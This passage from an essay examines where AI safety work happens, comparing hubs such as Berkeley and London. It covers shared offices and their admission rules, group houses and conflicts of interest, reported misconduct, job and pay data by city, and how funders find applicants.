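Research on scientific communities gives the worry some support. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes a comparison of published claims about how drugs affect genes. Claims from centralised research communities were much less likely to replicate, because the experiments behind them were not independent.

Computer simulations suggest that close contact among scientists can do harm under some conditions. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), simulated scientists under no pressure to conform usually reached the right answer, whatever their pattern of contacts. With that pressure, the pattern affected how well they did, and some acted against their own correct beliefs. In the simulations of *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), a community occasionally agreed on a wrong answer, but only when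 the problem was hard and everyone was in contact with everyone else. AI safety is uncomfortably similar, since its problems are hard and people rely on one another for jobs and recommendations. But when a simulated community split into unconnected groups, some groups could never correct their mistakes.

Defenders of close circles reply that they let people choose colleagues quickly. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for a new team, told Transformer that choosing someone familiar was much easier than vetting a stranger. Speed matters more to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

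Spreading the field across more cities might not make its views much more varied. Researchers in Denver who read LessWrong and apply to Coefficient Giving would hear many of the same opinions as those in Berkeley. They would face less pressure from housemates and friends, which might help. But a second large funder with different views could do more to broaden the range of opinion than several new offices.

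### Dependence on two countries

Most of the field's hubs are in the United States and Britain, so political changes in either country can disrupt it. Bhattacharya (2026), in *US is losing immigrant tech talent due to H-1B visa uncertainty*, reported that technology workers were choosing other countries because they could not count on the H-1B, an American visa for skilled workers. Some American scientists are leaving too. Hamilton (2026), in *After Trump's re-election, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K*, cited a March 2025 survey of more than 1,600 scientists in the United States, 75% of whom were considering leaving. Considering a move is much easier than making one, and most AI safety nonprofits depend less on federal money than university scientists do. One of the scientists Hamilton interviewed was moving to University College London, so trouble in one country can benefit a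 hub in the other. These political risks are a reason to have hubs under several governments, though a second hub in California would not reduce them.

Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* makes the related argument that concentrating the AI industry as a whole in the Bay Area, Seattle, New York and Boston is bad for AI development and American economic growth. Brookings counts Seattle among the places where AI work is already too concentrated, although it would be a new hub for AI safety.

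### The questions that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that neither side has established.

Access to AI safety careers depends partly on how employers and funders judge applicants. If they mostly look at published work and test results, applicants can supply those from anywhere. If they rely on the word of someone who has watched the applicant work, living nearby helps a lot, at least for people who can get into the offices and events where they would meet such people.

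If matthes is right that the benefits of a hub fall off after one to three months, a long visit might be nearly as good as a move. But some people need more than a visit. One participant in *One hub or many* was too shy to post on LessWrong until they lived with the forum's team, and even then cried for an hour before the first attempt. A fair test would compare people who stayed in a hub after a fellowship with similar people who went home.

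In *Where would we set up the next EA hubs?*, mariushobbhahn, MaxRa and colleagues (2022) noted that many EAs had gone to live in the Bahamas, some of them temporarily, and concluded that many would move if the outcome justified it. But those people were already in the movement and free to go, so their example does not show how many others never applied for a job because they could not leave home.

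One participant in *One hub or many* observed that good organisers usually want a job in the field and move to wherever the jobs are. To last, a new hub therefore needs local employers, organisers who are content to keep organising, or enough members to replace those who leave. Established hubs are hard to move for much the same reason. MIRI planned to leave the Bay Area but never did, although Jones thought its plan had a better chance than most. Jones saw the best opportunities for new gathering places in insular areas of work, where people depend less on colleagues outside their speciality.

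## Offices, coworking spaces and group houses, and who gets into them

Many of the people worth meeting in Berkeley or London work in a few shared offices that choose their members. In summer 2022, ES and Vaidehi, two members of the EA community in the East Bay, which includes Berkeley, wrote a guide for newcomers. They wrote that Berkeley's two main offices were close to the downtown train station, but kept the addresses private. Anyone could apply to join at least one of the offices, but applicants were unlikely to get in. The criteria were "not always legible", so people who were turned down might never learn why.

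The offices are now easier to find and apply to, but living nearby still doesn't entitle anyone to a desk. People who live nearby can go to public events and accept at short notice when a member invites them to lunch as a guest. How much this helps them depends on the office.

### What four offices charge

The table compares the main shared offices in Berkeley, London and San Francisco. Mox (San Francisco) and LISA publish price lists, though LISA's is undated. FAR.AI gave the size of its Berkeley office, FAR.Labs, in a 2025 job advertisement for a *Co-working Space Manager*. Constellation gave the size of its office in an advertisement for a *Program Manager, Hosting*.

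| Office | Opened | Size | Price for one person | Short visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation, Berkeley | 2021 | Over 100 people a week | – | For selected people |
| FAR.Labs, Berkeley | 2023 | Over 40 people | Set to cover running costs | Free for up to four weeks |
| LISA, London | 2023 | Several organisations, plus researchers from over 50 others | £30 a day or £450 a month; own space £648 a month | Free for a limited number |
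| Mox, San Francisco | 2025 | 183 members, with 50–80 people in on a typical day | $450–595 a month; own desk $850–995 | For guests of members and partner organisations |

Meals can add a lot to the price of a desk. At LISA, a hot desk with lunch and dinner every weekday costs £790 a month. LISA may offer a lower rate to researchers who can't afford that. For most people with a salary or a grant, though, getting accepted is probably harder than paying.

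### Constellation

Constellation's *Programs* offers ongoing access to "established individuals and organizations in our network" whose work fits its mission and benefits from being near that network. This is nearly circular, because the surest way to join the network is to spend time in the building. The hosting manager's job includes helping to "grow and curate the network", partly by approaching promising people directly and partly through relationships with key organisations. Someone unknown to people in those organisations is less likely to be approached.

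Constellation also accepts short visits from people in AI safety and security, and from experienced professionals in other industries who are considering joining the field. It runs funded programmes too, including the Astra Fellowship for emerging researchers and the Visiting Fellowship for people who already work on AI safety full time. More than 100 researchers came as visiting fellows for three months or longer in 2024. Access has widened since July 2022, when ES and Vaidehi found no application form and a space mainly for organisations already there.

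People who get in receive introductions from staff as well as a desk. A Constellation recruitment post from 2025 describes people starting to talk and soon working on something together. Alex Mallen, a former visiting fellow, credits the fellowship with a move to Berkeley and a job at Redwood Research, or at least with getting the job within a year. Constellation chose this testimonial for its website, so it can't show how common such outcomes are. But Mallen's claim is more specific than most praise for hubs because it addresses what would have happened without the fellowship.

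In 2022, according to ES and Vaidehi, Constellation also hosted staff from two funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the FTX Future Fund, along with nonprofits such as MIRI. The Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. Without access to the building, even a researcher who lived across the street had to write to grantmakers rather than meet them over lunch.

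### LISA

LISA opened in September 2023. By early 2025 its residents included Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, according to LISA's advertisement for a new chief executive. It also housed training programmes and fellowships, including ARENA, LASR Labs and the extension phase of MATS. Pivotal Research's fellows worked there from February to April 2026, as planned in its advertisement, *AI Safety Research Fellow*. For an early-career researcher, joining one of these programmes is probably the easiest way into the office, because the programme books the desks.

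Someone applying alone needs evidence of their research ability. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who set up LISA, planned to admit as residents mainly people with a record of good AI safety research "or a convincing reference". They would ask for references from MATS mentors, doctoral supervisors or employers, and would also consider "cultural fit". They thought researchers working alone were less productive, and wanted to give priority to those who already had mentors or collaborators. This is sensible for getting the most research out of a limited number of desks, but it disadvantages someone who wants a desk in order to find a first collaborator.

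An advisory board with representatives of the member organisations helps with admissions, so candidates' potential employers may also help decide who gets a desk. Members have little formal security once admitted, although membership matters more to their careers than it would at most private clubs. Like many such clubs, LISA reserves the right to withdraw membership from any person or organisation "in its complete discretion", according to its *Membership overview*.

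People who mostly work elsewhere can join at a lower tier, as visiting members. They can reserve a desk, use the communal areas and join the office's online chat. A doctoral student in Oxford could come in once a fortnight on this basis for £30 plus the train fare.

Philanthropy pays for much of this. Open Philanthropy recommended £1,268,000 for LISA's general costs in March 2025 (*London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). It also recommended a separate general grant of £563,600 and £640,000 over two years for the coworking space, bringing the total to almost £2.5 million. LISA therefore probably charges well below what its desks cost to provide, and the grants make the office affordable for researchers who may later apply to Open Philanthropy for their own funding.

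Some people also help run more than one of these offices. According to the Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, LISA's trustees include Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, which runs the next office on the list. Someone's reputation in one office may well affect their chances of getting into another.

### FAR.Labs

FAR.Labs opened in March 2023 and grew to about 30 members in roughly six months, most of them from four organisations. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, published by FAR.AI in 2023, invited one to three more organisations to join but only "perhaps a handful" of individuals, and said organisations had priority. Members' fees were meant to cover daily running costs, and grants were meant to pay for visitors and programmes.

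FAR.AI's *Programs* describes the best offer for an outsider, a free visit of up to four weeks, though visitors have to apply. Four weeks in the office would cover a good part of the one to three months that matthes estimates a newcomer needs to get most of the benefit of a hub. A visitor from Toronto would need a room in Berkeley for a month rather than a lease.

FAR.AI also makes grants to researchers, with $12 million from Coefficient Giving. It considers only people nominated by established experts, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications. Current recipients work at universities, including ETH Zurich, so grantees don't have to work in Berkeley. But having lunch at FAR.Labs for a month would be a good way for a researcher to meet people who might nominate them.

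### Mox

Mox is the easiest of the four to get into. It opened in February 2025 and calls itself San Francisco's largest AI safety coworking space. It also selects its members, but it looks for people who want to do focused work and contribute to the community, which is a much looser requirement than a record of safety research. Members can bring at least two guests a week.

Staff of partner organisations can use Mox for free. At first, Mox allowed them two visits a month and invited AI safety workers from Washington, London and other hubs to get in touch. Mox reported in a fundraising post that by early 2026 it had 19 partners, including MIRI, Redwood Research, GovAI and MATS, and that 144 people had taken part. A GovAI researcher visiting California can therefore use Mox without knowing anyone there, while an unaffiliated newcomer who lives nearby has to join, find a member to bring them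 or wait for an event.

Mox's looser test also lets in a wider mix of people. In its first year it rented private offices to 15 organisations. Some worked on AI safety or security, but one promoted animal welfare and another was building what it called a preschool for robots. One member said Mox had a higher density of people with the right values and abilities than any other coworking space. But a newcomer looking for a safety job will probably meet fewer employers in an afternoon there than at Constellation.

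In early 2026, Mox took in about $100,000 a month from memberships, offices and fellowships and spent about $130,000. It expected to break even by the end of the year, but had only a few months of reserves until donors gave $450,000 in March. Someone who moved to San Francisco mainly for Mox would have been relying on a fairly fragile institution.

### What outsiders can attend

All the offices except Constellation advertise events open to non-members, though organisers choose who attends some of them. Mox hosted 377 events in its first year, including fortnightly EA meetups and a hackathon for 300 people. It has also held an AI safety coworking day that included office hours with Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds small projects. Anyone who registered could ask him for advice without an introduction.

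LISA has advertised talks and hackathons in London, including a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill that drew more than 100 people. One of its mixers, *How can I make AI go well?*, gave priority to professionals who did not yet work in AI safety and matched them with people in the field. Discussion evenings at FAR.Labs, run with the group Ai Salon, don't have room for everyone. The hosts of one evening chose guests by the interest and passion shown in their registration forms.

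These events suit people who live nearby. A Londoner can go to a LISA talk every month for the price of a bus fare, and after a few evenings some of the regulars will know their name. But people rarely learn enough about someone from a few conversations over drinks to recommend them.

### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, has given the fullest account of what a shared office does for its members and what can go wrong. It opened the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, EA and rationality. In January 2023 it decided to close them, and their last day was 24 March. Lightcone then published the messages in which its head, Oliver Habryka, and his colleague Ben Pace had explained why.

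Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and people who came only for parties. In summer 2022 about 140 people had access and about 40 worked there in a given week, according to ES and Vaidehi. Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000 and contractors $5,000, for a total of $110,000. Lightcone's own staff time added perhaps $75,000 a year. Excluding staff time, the offices cost roughly $2,750 a month for each person working there in a typical week, or almost $800 for each person with access.

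Lightcone paid about one and a half times as much rent as it needed to. It had started in a serviced WeWork building to test quickly whether people wanted an office, and it had the space running in three weeks. It then spent about a year deciding where to move, and kept paying for the option to leave at short notice.

Pace wrote that, when deciding whom to let in, he had looked for people whose work on existential risk the team respected and people in good standing in the wider EA world. Good standing could mean having widely read research, major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, or a job at an organisation with such funding. He kept out people who had broken important norms, for example by lying or by sexual assault, and people whom many members would find scary or who lacked basic social skills. In the last year, he had relied mostly on good standing, and he had come to doubt that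 it was much evidence of a person's ethics or the quality of their work.

A rule like this helps people who have already had some success. A researcher with a large grant could get a desk because of it, then meet people at lunch who might recommend them for another. An equally able researcher who had just moved to Berkeley without a grant would have had a weaker case for admission, and so less chance of meeting people who could help them get one.

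Habryka wrote that he had felt strong social pressure to exclude "interesting but socially slightly awkward people", had given in to it, and thought this was "probably a terrible mistake". Because the admission reflects badly on his own project, it is more believable than a rejected applicant's complaint would be. It also suggests that the people kept out included some who would have done good work there and who would have found it hardest to make contacts at parties.

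Habryka also thought that Lightcone, Constellation and the arrival of more money and status had made the inner circles of the Bay Area community a lot worse. He ran one of the two main offices and was generally well informed, yet he worried about being left out of some important group. A newcomer who lives in Berkeley but has no desk at either office would probably worry about this too.

The offices also disappointed Pace because, he wrote, few new projects came from collaborations there, except between people who "already had a long history". This counts against the argument that hubs lead to chance collaborations. Even Habryka and Vaniver, whose party conversation led to the new LessWrong, already knew each other. Perhaps an office mostly helps people who already know each other do more together. But the offices were open for only 19 months, some collaborations take longer than that to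 produce anything, and Pace was giving an impression rather than a count.

Habryka had talked to many alignment researchers who found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and many of them said that leaving the city or keeping away from the core of the community had improved their ideas. He didn't know whether the evidence supported this. He also suspected that some of his own gloom came from seeing his community become more professional and less like the one he had enjoyed. The reports fit the worries about groupthink, but they are second-hand, and researchers who were thinking well in Berkeley had less reason to raise the subject.

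Pace also thought more people were coming for networking and well-paid jobs. One person who worked there often couldn't tell whether newcomers were interested in a piece of research or trying to work out how to get rewarded, because both kinds asked the same questions. An office that becomes known as a way to get hired attracts people who want to be hired, which makes it harder for members to judge whom to recommend.

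The offices may still have helped the people in them. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of three organisations based there (FAR.AI, AI Impacts and Encultured) and 13 other people, for about 45 minutes each. He learned of several good effects he hadn't known about and became more hopeful about building something similar. He had also seen people invest in one another through a series of maths talks and in teams working on shard theory, an account of how training shapes an AI system's values.

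The office closed mainly because of Habryka's doubts about the wider EA and AI safety world. He had assumed that this world was roughly on track and that helping it grow was good, but he was losing confidence in this even before FTX collapsed amid fraud. He also feared that safety researchers had helped start the leading AI companies and speed up a dangerous race. If he was right, an office that was excellent at getting people jobs and grants could have done more harm than a bad one. But a person deciding where to live can learn little from the closure about whether a desk there would have helped them.

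Members of the Lightcone Offices had about two months to find somewhere else. FAR.AI opened a Berkeley space in the month Lightcone's closed, and Constellation stayed open, so Berkeley still had two offices. But individuals who had relied on Lightcone for a desk now had to persuade someone else to give them one.

Lightcone's next venue, Lighthaven, also in Berkeley, mostly hosts conferences and programmes, including MATS. Lightcone later said that Lighthaven had 10–20 permanent residents, including its own team, whereas more than 100 people had more or less permanent access to the old offices. Lightcone also charges for most things at Lighthaven, which it thinks makes relations with users "a lot less weird and sycophantic". The reasoning is that people who depend on a host's generosity have a motive to flatter the host and are less free to complain than people who have paid.

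Charging excludes people without money, and Lightcone accepts that some worthwhile arrangements won't happen as a result. But outsiders can at least see a price and save up for it. Lightcone also thinks Lighthaven is less insular than the old offices, because its large events bring in people from neighbouring communities. Someone living in Chicago can attend one of those events, so Lighthaven gives people less reason to move to Berkeley than the offices did.

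### How group houses help

Group houses can be a way into the field for people without an office desk. In 2022, Berkeley's EA and rationalist houses and flats typically had three to nine residents and often had rooms free for short or long stays, according to ES and Vaidehi. Residents sometimes advertised rooms in Facebook groups, where newcomers could also post that they were looking. A private room within 15 minutes' walk of the two main offices usually cost $1,600–1,800 a month, and half of a shared bedroom $900–1,200. Demand could be high, and one house, the Lodge, was full for several weeks that August.

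A housemate can help in ways that an office can't. Suppose a newcomer rents a room in a house with an engineer from an evaluations group. The engineer might take the newcomer to the office as a guest. Over breakfast, the engineer mentions that the group needs someone to run experiments for a month. The newcomer asks about it, the engineer tells the manager that the newcomer is reliable, and the newcomer gets a trial before the manager has written an advertisement. Nobody has done anything improper, but a better candidate in Manchester had no chance to apply.

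There seem to be no figures on how many people find AI safety jobs through group houses. The evidence is personal accounts, including the story of how LessWrong 2.0 began and reports from people who have lived in or visited the houses. It is also unclear how much living in a house helps, because people who choose to live with six AI safety researchers are probably unusually committed to the field already, and some get the room because they know a resident.

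### When a housemate also hires or funds

The best-documented case of a shared house connecting a funder with an organisation it funded is Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced the grant of $30 million over three years in March 2017 and disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Both researchers were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

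Open Philanthropy wrote that sharing a city and having "some informal relationships" would help the two organisations communicate. Its main argument was that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, and that a board seat would let Open Philanthropy influence safety there. That judgement about OpenAI's importance has held up well, and someone with no friends at the company could have made it in 2017. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs, safety organisations and its own technical advisers, but it did not make clear in the announcement whether the two housemates were among those advisers.

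The disclosure therefore proves a conflict of interest, but not that the house led to the grant. The example is still useful to newcomers because it shows how close a funder and a grantee could be at the top of the field. An applicant outside that circle would have had to make the same case in a written proposal or a scheduled meeting.

Mixing home, work and romance can be dangerous for people with less power. TIME reported in 2023 that seven women connected to EA described misconduct in the community, from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. One of them had written on the EA Forum that men controlled most of the access to funding and opportunities. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* quotes Bloomberg's reporting, which included interviews with eight women about EA, rationalist and AI safety circles. Many had come for the ideas and then entered the social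 scene, often through group house parties.

One of TIME's interviewees later said, in remarks quoted in *EA, sexual harassment, and abuse*, that much professional networking in the Bay Area took place in houses without "oversight of HR departments or parent institutions", and that this created invisible barriers for women. *Why I spoke to TIME magazine*, a first-person account, warns that in Silicon Valley's hacker houses, where technology workers live together, a handful of men often control the leases and have considerable social and financial power. Hacker houses are a broader category than AI safety group houses, though the same person may well move between the two.

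Some EA Forum users objected to the complaint. TIME quoted one who called the woman's post "bigoted" against polyamorous people, and another who argued that it was "net-negative for solving the problem". Neither remark addresses her point about who controls money and opportunities. Other members took the reports seriously but didn't know what to do. One organiser, unsure whether to warn the hosts of a planned event about the TIME article, wrote of feeling "unequipped to deal with something like this".

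The allegations are testimony, and interviews with seven or eight women can't establish how common abuse is in AI safety or whether it is worse than in the rest of the technology industry. The two outlets may also have interviewed some of the same women. But if a newcomer's landlord is also their manager, the newcomer could lose their room, job and best reference at once after a quarrel over rent or a refused sexual advance. Someone who complains may also find that the people handling the complaint are friends of the person it concerns. A shared house has no human resources department to turn to, although having one doesn't guarantee fair treatment.

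*Why I spoke to TIME magazine* advises women to choose communities with working policies on harassment and assault, and to ask other women about a community before joining. Another way to lower the risk is to rent from a stranger and visit the group houses for dinner. In 2022, the Lodge and a second Berkeley house, the Burrow, held monthly dinners as part of the local EA group's events. But keeping home and work apart is easiest for people who can pay $1,800 for a room of their own. Someone who can afford only half a bedroom, and found it through the person offering them work, has much less choice.

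## Where jobs and grants go

Vacancy boards show roughly what share of AI safety jobs are in Berkeley. It is harder to tell whether funders favour people who live nearby, because they publish long lists of grant recipients but apparently no totals by city.

### Vacancies by city

In a March 2023 count from 80,000 Hours' job board, 54% of roles were in San Francisco and 14% were in London (*Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*).

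*Jobs*, a public board for AI safety and related causes, gives a date and one or more locations for each post, so it allows a newer count. Employers posted 46 AI safety jobs there between 23 February and 6 March 2026. The count excludes fellowships, courses, grants, expressions of interest and jobs in other causes, such as biosecurity and animal welfare.

| Location | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
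| Bay Area only | 16 | 35% |
| Bay Area or another US city | 3 | 7% |
| London | 4 | 9% |
| Washington, DC | 4 | 9% |
| Other cities | 12 | 26% |
| Remote within the US | 2 | 4% |
| Remote worldwide | 5 | 11% |

A post with any remote option counts as remote, even if it also listed a city. One senior British government job, open to people in London, Darlington or Manchester, counts under London. Some posts were borderline AI safety jobs, and another reader might add or remove three or four.

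If the three posts that offered a choice of American cities count towards the Bay Area, its share was 41%, down from 54% in 2023. But this is weak evidence of a decline. The 2023 figure covered every live vacancy on a different board, while the new one covers two weeks of new posts. The new sample is also small, and 19 Bay Area jobs out of 46 is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 56%. Seven of the 19 were at one employer, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and most of those were in communications. Without those seven, the Bay Area's share falls to 31%.

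The two-week count in March probably understates London's importance. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours published the number of open roles at many of the employers on its job board, about 280 roles in total. Employers it placed only on the American West Coast had 94, including 39 at Anthropic and 28 at OpenAI. Employers it placed only in the UK had 49, including 28 at Google DeepMind. The ratio is about two to one, compared with almost five to one in March. However, 80,000 Hours gave locations for whole employers rather than individual roles, and some are too simple. It placed Google DeepMind in the UK, but the EA movement's *Opportunities Board* has advertised a DeepMind safety engineer role in San Francisco, Mountain View or New York.

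London also does well over a longer period. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of posts on 80,000 Hours' job board, up to March 2026. The London-based AI Security Institute accounted for 215 of them, not far behind Anthropic's 253. Zurek did not break the posts down by city. A reasonable guess from all these counts is that the Bay Area has between a third and a half of advertised AI safety jobs and London between a tenth and a fifth.

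Oxford had none of the 46 jobs. The 12 in other cities included two at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, and one each in Boston, Paris, Tel Aviv, Zurich and Cambridge, England. Three were at German universities, in Bonn, Stuttgart and Potsdam.

Only four of the 46 jobs were marked as entry-level. Three were the German university posts, and the fourth was a junior job at a policy group in Washington. All 23 jobs in the Bay Area and London required at least a year's experience, and many required five or more. London's openings for beginners in those two weeks were training programmes, such as LASR Labs and ARENA.

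Employers also look for different skills in different places. In Zurek's data, 49% of posts at AI companies listed information security skills and 37% listed research skills. Among posts at nonprofits, 47% listed research skills and 21% listed outreach skills. So a security engineer has a stronger reason to look at San Francisco's companies than a newcomer with only research experience does.

### Jobs that no board shows

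Job boards leave out jobs that employers fill privately. Gergo guessed that 30–50% of paid roles are filled this way, and Zurek expects leadership and senior jobs to be especially scarce in the public data. If private hiring relies on people who meet in shared offices, the hubs' share of all jobs is larger than their share of advertised jobs. But an employer in Berkeley can also privately hire a former colleague in Toronto, so the size of the difference is unclear.

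Candidates can also reach these employers through 80,000 Hours, whose headhunters search a database of more than 16,000 people on behalf of hiring managers. A person in Nairobi can be in the database without having met anyone in London. According to De Santis, who works at 80,000 Hours, the headhunters ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter of 2026. For each search, a headhunter talks to the hiring manager, uses an AI system to rank the candidates, looks through the top 100 to 300 and sends on the most promising.

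The service can't replace a local network yet. It has helped place more than 40 people since 2025, though managers contacted its suggested candidates more than 2,000 times in that quarter alone. About half of the people hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database. Presumably some answered an advert and others knew someone, but 80,000 Hours doesn't give the proportions.

### Which jobs require a move

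The strictest job adverts name only one city. In September 2026, the *Opportunities Board* listed an OpenAI job in San Francisco for an alignment interpretability researcher, paying $295,000 to $500,000 a year. The AI Security Institute's February 2026 advert for someone to lead a team that attacks AI safeguards also named only one city, London. An older list on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky's blog, said the institute's jobs were in London but could be done remotely within the UK, so a candidate in Manchester could ask about remote work before ruling one out.

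A member of LessWrong's small team explained on *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* why employers insist on an office. The team could build ordinary website features remotely, perhaps losing only 30–40% of its performance. But it spent much of its time working out what it should be doing, and the writer thought people needed to be together in person for that. The writer had also wanted remote alignment work, but changed their mind after failing to find any.

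Many nonprofits and funders prefer a hub but will consider people elsewhere. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised a *Headhunting Associate / Specialist* job, preferably based in London, the Bay Area or Washington. Remote candidates could apply if their working day overlapped with British or American working hours by a few hours. The last stage of selection was a paid assessment over several days, preferably in person. For a podcast production job, 80,000 Hours strongly preferred someone who could come to its London studio at least once a week.

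The best hub depends on the work. The funder Longview Philanthropy's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* ranked locations differently for its two roles. For the generalist, the order was London or Washington, then remote work from San Francisco, then remote work from elsewhere in the United States. For the specialist in American policy, Washington came first and London last. San Francisco was not the first choice for either role.

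Longview employs people only in the United States and Britain, and many other remote jobs are open in just one country. In June 2026, *Effective altruism jobs* listed two senior operations jobs at Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group, that people could do from anywhere in the United States. Encode wanted its director of federal affairs to work in Washington.

Some jobs are fully remote, including some that involve deciding who gets grants. The Transformative AI Fund, a new source of small grants, advertised for an associate programme officer in summer 2026, and the *Opportunities Board* listed the job as remote. The Centre for Effective Altruism's listing, *Associate Program Officer, Transformative AI Fund*, also appeared on a Singapore job site.

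Some jobs listed as remote are still tied to particular places. OpenAI listed a job testing biological safeguards as remote, but with San Francisco and Seattle in brackets. ERA, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge, listed a research manager's job as "Remote (Cambridge, UK)". The Safe AI Forum, which organises international meetings, advertised a remote job but strongly preferred people in Britain, on the American East Coast or in the Bay Area, according to *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Events Associate*.

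Remote posts were also mostly for support staff. Of the seven in the March count, five were in operations, programmes and communications, and two were for researchers or data scientists, at Epoch AI and AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research. AI Safety Careers' *Remote AI Safety Jobs* listed 97 of the site's roughly 500 roles in May 2026, but it includes work that most people in the field wouldn't recognise as AI safety, such as hourly legal tutoring for xAI's models. An interpretability researcher who can't move has very few employers to try, and fewer than an operations manager would.

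### Pay inside and outside the hubs

80,000 Hours sets pay partly by location, and published the ranges for its headhunting job.

| Where the employee lives | Annual pay, August 2026 | Compared with the hub in the same currency |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $136,000–176,000 | – |
| Washington, DC | $119,000–155,000 | 12% less |
| Elsewhere in the US | $104,000–135,000 | 23% less |
| London | £84,000–109,000 | – |
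| Elsewhere in the world | £72,000–94,000 | 14% less |

The salary ranges for a second, slightly more senior job at 80,000 Hours follow nearly the same proportions. An American who works remotely therefore earns $32,000–41,000 less than a colleague in San Francisco. If tax takes 40% of the difference, the colleague has $1,600–2,050 more a month before paying for housing.

The extra pay would roughly cover the 2022 rent of a private room near Berkeley's main offices. Remote workers pay rent too, so a single person happy in a shared house would probably save more in the Bay Area. A family might not, because renting the $4,100 Ward Street house instead of, say, a $2,000 home elsewhere would add $2,100 a month, slightly more than the extra pay. Both Berkeley rents are old, and current ones are likely to make Berkeley look worse.

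London's extra pay covers less of its housing costs. The extra pay is £12,000 at the bottom of the range, or about £7,000 after income tax and national insurance. By matthes's estimate, the equivalent of that £70,000 Sheffield flat would cost £140,000–350,000 more in London. Borrowing that extra amount at 5% would cost £7,000–17,500 a year in interest alone. On these figures, someone living in London will at best have as much money left as someone who does the same job from Sheffield, and usually less.

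Pay also varies by employer, often by much more than it varies by location. OpenAI's range for the interpretability researcher starts $119,000 above the top of 80,000 Hours' San Francisco range. The jobs need different skills, so few people choose directly between them. But for a researcher who could get an offer from OpenAI, the main drawback of staying in Denver is being unable to take it, and 80,000 Hours' 23% discount greatly understates that loss. The discount is a fair estimate of the loss for an operations manager who could realistically work only for nonprofits.

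Funders also pay more in the hubs. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) preferred candidates in the Bay Area and offered them higher pay in its late 2025 job advert, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*. It was also open to remote staff and would pay for them to have a workspace outside their homes.

### How funders find applicants

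Grants should be less tied to place than jobs, because a researcher can write an application anywhere. For years the obvious place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or 50% of those not rejected at first glance. The median applicant waited 29 days for a response.

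The fund closed in August 2026, when its managers decided to spend their time on other work. Its departing head wanted to preserve a place where people with early projects could apply at any time "without needing an introduction", according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The Transformative AI Fund is meant to be that place, and it started with about $0.9 million of the old fund's money. It accepts applications all year and typically gives $10,000–150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Its founders expect open applications to bring in good projects they wouldn't have known to look for.

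Anyone eligible can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but a proposal is guaranteed consideration in the main evaluation only if it first wins a "speculation grant", a smaller and faster award. The people who award these grants are "trusted individuals" chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, and some are anonymous. The fund says that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Its evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, can occasionally add an application that hasn't, and they can invite organisations to apply.

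Each recommender then estimates how much good more money would do for each project, and Tallinn decides how much to rely on each recommender. An applicant therefore doesn't need the whole panel to agree, and one enthusiastic recommender whom Tallinn trusts may be enough. This helps unusual projects and people whose work a recommender already knows well.

Manifund gives individuals, called regranters, money to grant to projects on its site, according to *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders. A researcher in Belgrade can post a proposal that all the regranters can see. But a regranter has to notice the proposal and feel confident about funding a stranger, and can more easily support someone whose work they have followed for a year.

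Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025. It publishes requests for proposals, which academics and independent researchers can answer, and gives general support to organisations such as Redwood Research. Its grantmakers also seek out opportunities and sometimes help start projects that nobody has proposed. Their duties include building strong relationships with leading safety researchers and learning their views.

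A newer platform, *Lightcone Commons*, may make applicants less dependent on knowing funders. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone launched it in July 2026 and expected donors to give $15–25 million in the first round. A person with no contacts can submit one proposal, using a form with four required parts, and have several large donors consider it. The platform also imported recent applications to the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. But evaluators can recommend people who never applied, and some donors give chosen individuals a budget to spend immediately. Habryka hoped that most successful applicants would eventually get some of their money this way within one or two weeks.

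### References and personal acquaintance

None of these funders requires applicants to live in a hub. Living near one could still help, because grantmakers have many applications and little time, and they can judge someone they know more quickly.

Grant evaluators can have very little time for each application. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described being a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Even after the speculation grants had filtered out the rest, the panel had more than 200 applications to consider, and each recommender was supposed to spend about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and had evaluated many of the applicants before, but still felt badly short of time. Another recommender complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process was slow and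 bad for applicants, though they thought the final decisions were moderately good.

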